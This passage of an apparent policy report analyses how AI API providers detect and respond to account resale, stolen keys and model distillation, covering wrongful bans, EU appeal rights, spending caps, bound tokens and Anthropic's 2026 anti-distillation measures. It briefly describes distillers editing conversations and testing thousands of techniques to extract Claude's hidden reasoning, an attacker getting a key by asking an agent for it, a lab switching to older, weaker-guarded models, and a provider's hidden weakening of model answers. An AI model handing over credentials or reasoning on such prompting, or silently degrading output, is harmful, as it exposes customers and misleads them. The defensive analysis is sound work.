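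Streaming companies can also tolerate many mistakes because their lockouts are short. In their pay-television study, Zhang and Challis flagged nearly two million of 30.6 million accounts. If 5% of those were honest households, and each spent five minutes entering a code to end a lockout, about 99,000 households would lose some 8,200 hours between them. Belo's 60 users lost access for 15 hours each, or 900 hours in all, although some of that was outside working time. By this crude measure, which counts an hour of entertainment the same as an hour of work, nine or ten wrongful bans like Belo's would do as much harm as 99,000 streaming lockouts.

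### The right to reasons and an appeal

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users of many online services a right to know why they have lost an account. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) explains that the service must state the facts it relied on, which law or contract term the user broke, how the facts show this, and how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose its use of automation. Software may write the explanation, so even a company that bans millions of accounts could comply.

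One user in Georgia shared a ban letter that mentioned "a large number of signals associated with your account" but no specific violation. Georgia is outside the EU. In the EU, such a letter would probably be too vague if Article 17 applied. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that a court found X, formerly Twitter, in breach of the article because its first two explanations for restricting a user's account didn't give the exact reasons.

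Providers can reasonably object to giving full explanations, because an account farmer who is told that a device identifier linked the account to 40 others learns which detail to change. But a provider could say that it suspects resale and believes the account is linked to others, without naming the signal or the threshold. An honest agency would then know to send the provider its contracts with clients. The Act requires reasons only as specific as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which seems to allow this.

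It is less clear that the Act covers bans for credential abuse. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a service to give reasons when it acts because the "information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks the service's terms. A harmful prompt fits that description, but selling a key or signing up from the wrong country is conduct rather than information. Husovec argues that lawmakers meant the Act's rules on moderation to cover behaviour as well as content. On that reading a reseller might be entitled to reasons, though he stresses that Article 17 is narrower than the Act's general definition of moderation.

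The Act also exempts a service from explaining its decision when it removes deceptive, high-volume commercial content or has no electronic contact details for the user. A pool of throwaway accounts might fall under the contact-details exception if its email addresses had expired. The commercial-content exception is aimed at spam and probably wouldn't cover private prompts.

The right to appeal within the company covers fewer services. Article 20 applies to online platforms, which store information and also spread it to the public. An API that returns answers only to the customer who asked doesn't obviously spread anything to the public, so Article 20 may not apply to it. Online platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after telling the user of the decision, and Prighter lists account suspension and termination among the decisions users can challenge. Users can also take disputes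 to an outside body.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. But the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and the status of ordinary chat remains unsettled. A search engine isn't automatically a hosting service or an online platform, so a banned ChatGPT user may gain no new right of appeal.

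The General Data Protection Regulation may help where the Digital Services Act doesn't. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it, the person can still ask for human review. A court might not consider the loss of a chatbot subscription serious enough, although a freelancer who depends on it for income would have a stronger case. Only individuals have this right, so a company in Belo's position would have to rely mainly on its contract.

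## What should a provider do about a suspected account?

A provider needs to be nearly certain before it bans an account, because wrongful bans do so much harm. Milder responses let it act earlier and on weaker evidence. The table lists seven, from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What an honest customer loses | What an abuser must spend to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | A few minutes | Nothing |
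| Lower rate limits | Speed on large jobs | The price of more accounts to carry the same traffic |
| Spending cap | All service once spending reaches the cap | The price of more accounts |
| Step-up verification | A few minutes and some privacy, or the account if they have no accepted ID | A forgery or a recruit for each account, perhaps $30 |
| Loss of some features | Any product that relied on them | The cost of finding another source |
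| Suspension | All access until a reviewer restores it (15 hours at Belo) | The price of one replacement account |
| Ban on a whole pool | All access, for every account the provider linked by mistake | New identities, cards and proxies for the whole pool, plus any unspent credit |

The right response also depends on who controls the account. If a thief has only a customer's key, the provider can disable that key and leave the rest of the account working. The customer has to install a new key, which may interrupt its service for an hour or two, but suspending the account would harm the customer more without stopping the thief any sooner.

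### Warnings, limits and caps

A warning works best on people who share credentials casually, since many of them don't know the rule and gain little by breaking it. A professional reseller loses nothing from a warning and learns which accounts the provider suspects.

Even mild enforcement can make customers angry. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* describes the reaction when Anthropic stopped outside programs from running on its subscriptions. The developer banteg called the move "the gentlest it could've been", because users got a polite message and kept their accounts, but David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called it "very customer hostile".

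Lower rate limits hurt an operator only if its accounts each send many requests. With a limit of 200 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500. Moonshot's accounts, at under six requests a day, would have been unaffected. An honest developer whose agents send 3,000 requests a day would have most of those requests blocked.

Spending caps are most useful against theft. Google lets customers set a monthly limit on each project's Gemini spending, but warns in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that a cap takes about ten minutes to work and that customers pay for anything spent in the meantime. In the Mexican theft described earlier, charges averaged about $29 a minute, so a $500 cap would have kept the bill to roughly $800 instead of $82,314. However, a cap also takes a legitimate customer's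 product offline when spending reaches the limit, which may happen on the product's busiest day.

Torii, which sells tools for managing business software, reports that OpenAI removed its hard spending caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Torii argues that sellers adjust such controls to suit their own billing. A provider does have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from a thief's requests whenever it makes the customer pay for them, but the timing of the changes doesn't prove that OpenAI acted for that reason.

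### Taking away a feature, openly or secretly

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to power OpenClaw and similar agent tools. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), they could still use Claude in those tools if they paid through the API or a new pay-as-you-go option. The change removed a cheap source of supply for anyone reselling a subscription through such a tool, while honest users kept access but lost the fixed price.

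A provider can instead restrict the most dangerous capabilities to users it has vetted. In its September report, Anthropic concluded that this was the only safe way to provide frontier biology capabilities, because classifiers can't reliably detect a user's intent.

A provider could also weaken the model's answers without telling the customer. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June announcement that Claude Fable 5 would do this for some requests related to developing competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

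An operator who doesn't know about the restriction has no reason to switch accounts. But an honest researcher who triggers it pays for worse answers, may draw wrong conclusions from them and can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. An open refusal would let the researcher rephrase the request or complain. Anthropic's developer guide now lists help with competing models among the categories the company refuses openly, so it may have abandoned the hidden restriction.

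### Lower limits for new accounts

Some measures make every account, suspected or not, less valuable to a reseller. For example, Google caps spending based on payment history, as its *Billing* explains. The last column shows how many accounts an operator would need in order to spend $100,000 within these caps.

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Spending cap | Accounts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
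| 1 | Links an active billing account | $250 | 400 |
| 2 | Has paid $100, and three days have passed since the first payment | $2,000 | 50 |
| 3 | Has paid $1,000, and 30 days have passed | $20,000 to over $100,000 | 5 or fewer |

The $1,000 buys a reseller $1,000 of model use to sell, so it isn't really a penalty. The 30-day wait is more of an obstacle, if the provider can find the account within that time.

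Caps work much better against busy pools than quiet ones. At the earlier estimate of 5 to 12 cents per exchange, an average account on Alibaba's busiest day used $43 to $103 of service. At that rate, it would have reached a $250 cap in two to six days. Moonshot's accounts used $3 to $7 each in ten days, far below that cap. A low cap also pushes operators to spread their work over more accounts, which makes each account look less suspicious.

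Google also asks new customers to buy credit in advance. They can switch to paying after use once they have a consistent payment history, according to Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend*. Someone who steals a prepaid customer's key can spend only the remaining balance, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups.

Honest companies that grow quickly run into the same limits. A user named Donald asked on Google's developer forum why Google couldn't "just charge us and let us pay". A start-up that attracts a large audience in its first three days has no good option except to ask Google for an exception.

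### Keys that are harder to steal and sell

An ordinary API key works from any computer until somebody revokes it, which makes it easy to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic now let customers use their APIs without storing a permanent key.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes the steps. The customer's program usually runs on a platform, such as a cloud service or GitHub, that can give it a signed statement of its identity. The program sends this statement to OpenAI, which checks the signature and looks for a matching rule created by the customer's administrator. If exactly one rule matches, OpenAI returns a short-lived access token (one hour in OpenAI's example). Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a very similar system.

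A thief who copied such a token could use it for an hour at most, while METR's attacker used a stolen key for three weeks. But a thief who can still reach the customer's server may be able to collect new tokens from it. METR's attacker got the key by asking an agent for it, and could perhaps have asked for a new token every hour.

OpenAI can also tie a token to a certificate, a digital identity document with a matching private key. The program must prove that it holds the private key when it collects the token and again when it uses it, so a copied token is useless by itself. If the private key is an ordinary file, a thief might copy that too. Storing the key in a security chip can prevent copying, but the program then works only on the machine with that chip.

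Google offers a simpler kind of binding that lets customers restrict a key to particular websites, network addresses or mobile apps, according to Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*. A key tied to the Mexican team's server address would have been useless to anyone who couldn't send requests from that server.

These methods do little against a willing reseller, because a relay can renew its own tokens and send everything from one approved machine. But they make it harder to sell bare keys, because the seller would have to keep supplying fresh tokens or forward the buyer's traffic. The seller would then be running a relay, with servers and logins that an investigator might find.

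Honest developers have to do extra work. A hobbyist may have no identity service to connect, and a long job will fail halfway if its programmer didn't build in token renewal. Keys tied to a network address stop working when a developer takes a laptop home or a company moves to another cloud host. Programs that run on whatever server is free may have no fixed address.

OpenAI and Anthropic make their systems optional, and Anthropic's ordinary keys still work alongside the new tokens. Google went further, announcing in June 2026 that Gemini had stopped accepting keys that weren't restricted to specific Google services. Truffle Security, which investigates leaked keys, explains that a key made for Google Maps could start working for Gemini, without any notice, if someone turned on Gemini in the same project. Google also planned to replace all standard Gemini keys by September with a new type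 that it can block quickly after a leak.

In *Account restricted to AQ. tokens*, a developer complained that after the change they could create only the new type of key, which Gemini then rejected. Even so, a compulsory change probably prevents more theft than an optional one, because people who publish keys by accident are unlikely to have set up a safer alternative.

### Ban now or keep watching?

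When a provider has found part of a pool, it can ban those accounts immediately or leave them running while it looks for the rest.

The argument for an immediate ban is that the abuse continues while the provider watches. A one-day delay on Alibaba's busiest day would have given it nearly 3 million more exchanges. The victim of a stolen key keeps being charged for the thief's use, and even one more answer could help a dangerous biology project.

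Banning only some of the accounts in a pool warns its operator. If a provider bans 300 accounts from a pool of 1,000, the other 700 can carry the same traffic by each sending 43% more requests. The operator can also work out what the 300 had in common and change it. Banning the whole pool at once interrupts the operator's service, which may drive away paying customers. If the operator loses the accounts one at a time, it pays as much to replace them, but its customers may never notice.

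Watching a suspected account can also reveal what a campaign is for. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it "unprecedented visibility" into the process, from collecting data to launching the model. This knowledge can help a provider recognise later campaigns, but watching also gives a campaign time to collect more data, and MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges in all.

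Alibaba's quick move to a second pool after Anthropic banned its first can support either waiting or banning promptly. Anthropic may have acted before it had found everything, but more monitoring might not have connected the second pool to Alibaba if that pool had been idle or serving other customers until then. The ban may have exposed the connection, because thousands of accounts would have suddenly started sending Alibaba's fixed instruction. Before banning a pool, a provider should therefore prepare to look for such a shift.

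If the harm continues at a steady rate, watching an account for a week before banning it is worthwhile only if the fuller ban keeps the operator out for at least a week longer than an immediate ban would. Qian thought that a relay's suppliers could rebuild it within hours, in which case a long wait is seldom worthwhile. The provider may not need to wait long anyway, since Khilar's timing method could find most members of some pools within 20 minutes.

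The provider should act at once on stolen keys and dangerous biology. It can wait a few days on cheap resale, where another day does little damage. Lower limits would reduce the harm in the meantime, although the operator might notice them. Distillation is of intermediate urgency, so the provider can block the most valuable requests immediately and delay bans until it has identified the accounts in the pool.

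### Anthropic's October 2026 measures

A provider can make abuse less rewarding without first finding every abusive account, as Anthropic's defences against distillation show. Anthropic described these defences on 12 October 2026, although some had started earlier.

Anthropic first restricted new accounts, where it saw the most distillation. API accounts opened since 31 August have less freedom to edit a long conversation while Claude is still working on it, because distillers used such edits to uncover Claude's hidden reasoning. Older accounts were exempt at first, which probably made them more valuable to resellers. Anthropic has since applied the restriction to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

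The restriction may also cause errors for legitimate software that shortens or rewrites earlier messages to save space. Developers can set the API to discard the affected reasoning instead, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic provides new tools for the most common edits, and people who use its own apps don't have to change anything.

On 24 September 2026, Anthropic also resumed charging API customers for some requests that its safeguards refuse before Claude writes anything. It had stopped billing for such refusals around the beginning of June. The charges apply to refusals related to biology, help with competing models, and attempts to extract reasoning, which Anthropic chose because its classifiers make few mistakes in those categories. Refusals related to hacking or more general harms are still free.

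At the assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a blocked request of 10,000 tokens costs the customer 5 cents. An honest company that sends 3,000 requests of this size and has three blocked by mistake would lose 15 cents. If its standard instructions trigger the classifier every time, it would pay $150 for 3,000 refusals, which also count against its rate limits.

The charge is also too small to stop a lab from looking for weaknesses. Anthropic's September report describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find which would reveal Claude's reasoning. At 5 cents each, 12,000 blocked requests would cost $600. Sending millions of requests that mostly fail would cost far more. According to 许, accounts that keep trying also get tighter usage limits.

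Anthropic reported a fall of 90 to 99% in Claude's reasoning tokens reaching the distillers it recognises. This figure doesn't measure how many accounts those distillers hold or how well their models perform after training.

It also provides almost no evidence about resale. Most of a relay's customers want working code or a finished translation, which the new safeguards don't withhold. So a relay could double its sales to programmers without extracting any more reasoning tokens. To show that resale had fallen, Anthropic would need different evidence, such as rising relay prices or fewer successful test purchases.

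### Abusers who pay and providers that guard less

许 reports that these defences cost Anthropic "meaningful" revenue because it refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth about $5 million, though the real price depends on the model and on how many of the tokens were output. Anthropic acknowledged that distillers are paying customers and that it would be easier for a company to do nothing.

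A provider's incentive to act depends on the type of abuse. The provider loses money directly when a reseller uses stolen cards or free credits. Distillation can help a competitor, so the provider has a commercial reason to stop it even when the distiller pays. The incentive is weakest when someone pays full price for requests that harm third parties, as the dating-app studio may have done.

Even a provider that works hard to stop abuse may only move it elsewhere. Anthropic's September report describes how Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards worked too well. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they thought these had weaker safeguards. A provider therefore has to protect its older models as well as its newest, or the operator can switch to an older one without leaving.

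A distiller's move to a competitor would count towards Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction even if the distiller collected just as much there. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's February memo to Congress suggested that the company's efforts to block distillation had not eliminated it either.

An operator who moves to another provider is still worse off if the next model is weaker or more expensive. But any one provider's figures greatly overstate the benefit to the public, which is a good argument for common minimum standards that include cloud platforms and routers. Anthropic has asked other developers and hosting companies to build similar defences for this reason.

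### Selling legally to the resellers' customers

Providers could also shrink the grey market by giving its customers a legal alternative. Netflix did this when it restricted password sharing but let subscribers pay to add members, and it gained subscribers overall.

Anthropic's treatment of agent tools is the closest equivalent, since it blocked cheap access and offered paid access instead. The makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, responded to the earlier restrictions by launching a $200 monthly plan that reportedly used a business API connection. So a legitimate company was ready to serve at least some of the affected users.

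Smaller plans might attract people who now split a subscription. If four people each pay $50 to share a $200 plan, a provider could instead sell each of them a $50 plan with a quarter of the allowance. The provider would earn the same amount, and the customers would no longer have to trust a stranger with their prompts. However, existing customers who use little of their $200 plan would switch to the cheaper one.

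Price cuts can't remove the whole market, though, because a provider that pays for its own computers can't match the prices of a seller who uses stolen cards. Some relays charge the official price or more, and their customers presumably want something else, such as a local payment method or access from an unsupported country.

Wider regional access would help those customers most, including many of the researchers Zhang and colleagues found using relays. If a provider sold to verified universities in unsupported countries, it would know who they were, and fewer honest people would share relays with abusers. But Anthropic excludes China for national security reasons, which cheaper plans or better verification wouldn't resolve. A lab could also recruit a university customer to collect answers for it. Limited access to less capable models might be a compromise, though it wouldn't satisfy people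 who use relays to get the best models.

Licensed resellers are a more practical option in supported countries. A provider could require them to verify their customers, accept local payment methods and attach a stable, anonymous customer number to every request. The provider could then limit or block one abusive customer without cutting off the reseller's others. Providers would first have to support many more separate identities, since Anthropic's limit of 100 workspaces per organisation is far too low for a large reseller.

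Resellers might resist identifying their customers, because the provider also sells directly and could use the data to take their best clients. A contract could let the reseller withhold a customer's name until the provider presents evidence of abuse. The provider would then depend on the reseller's honesty and need to check it with audits and occasional test purchases.
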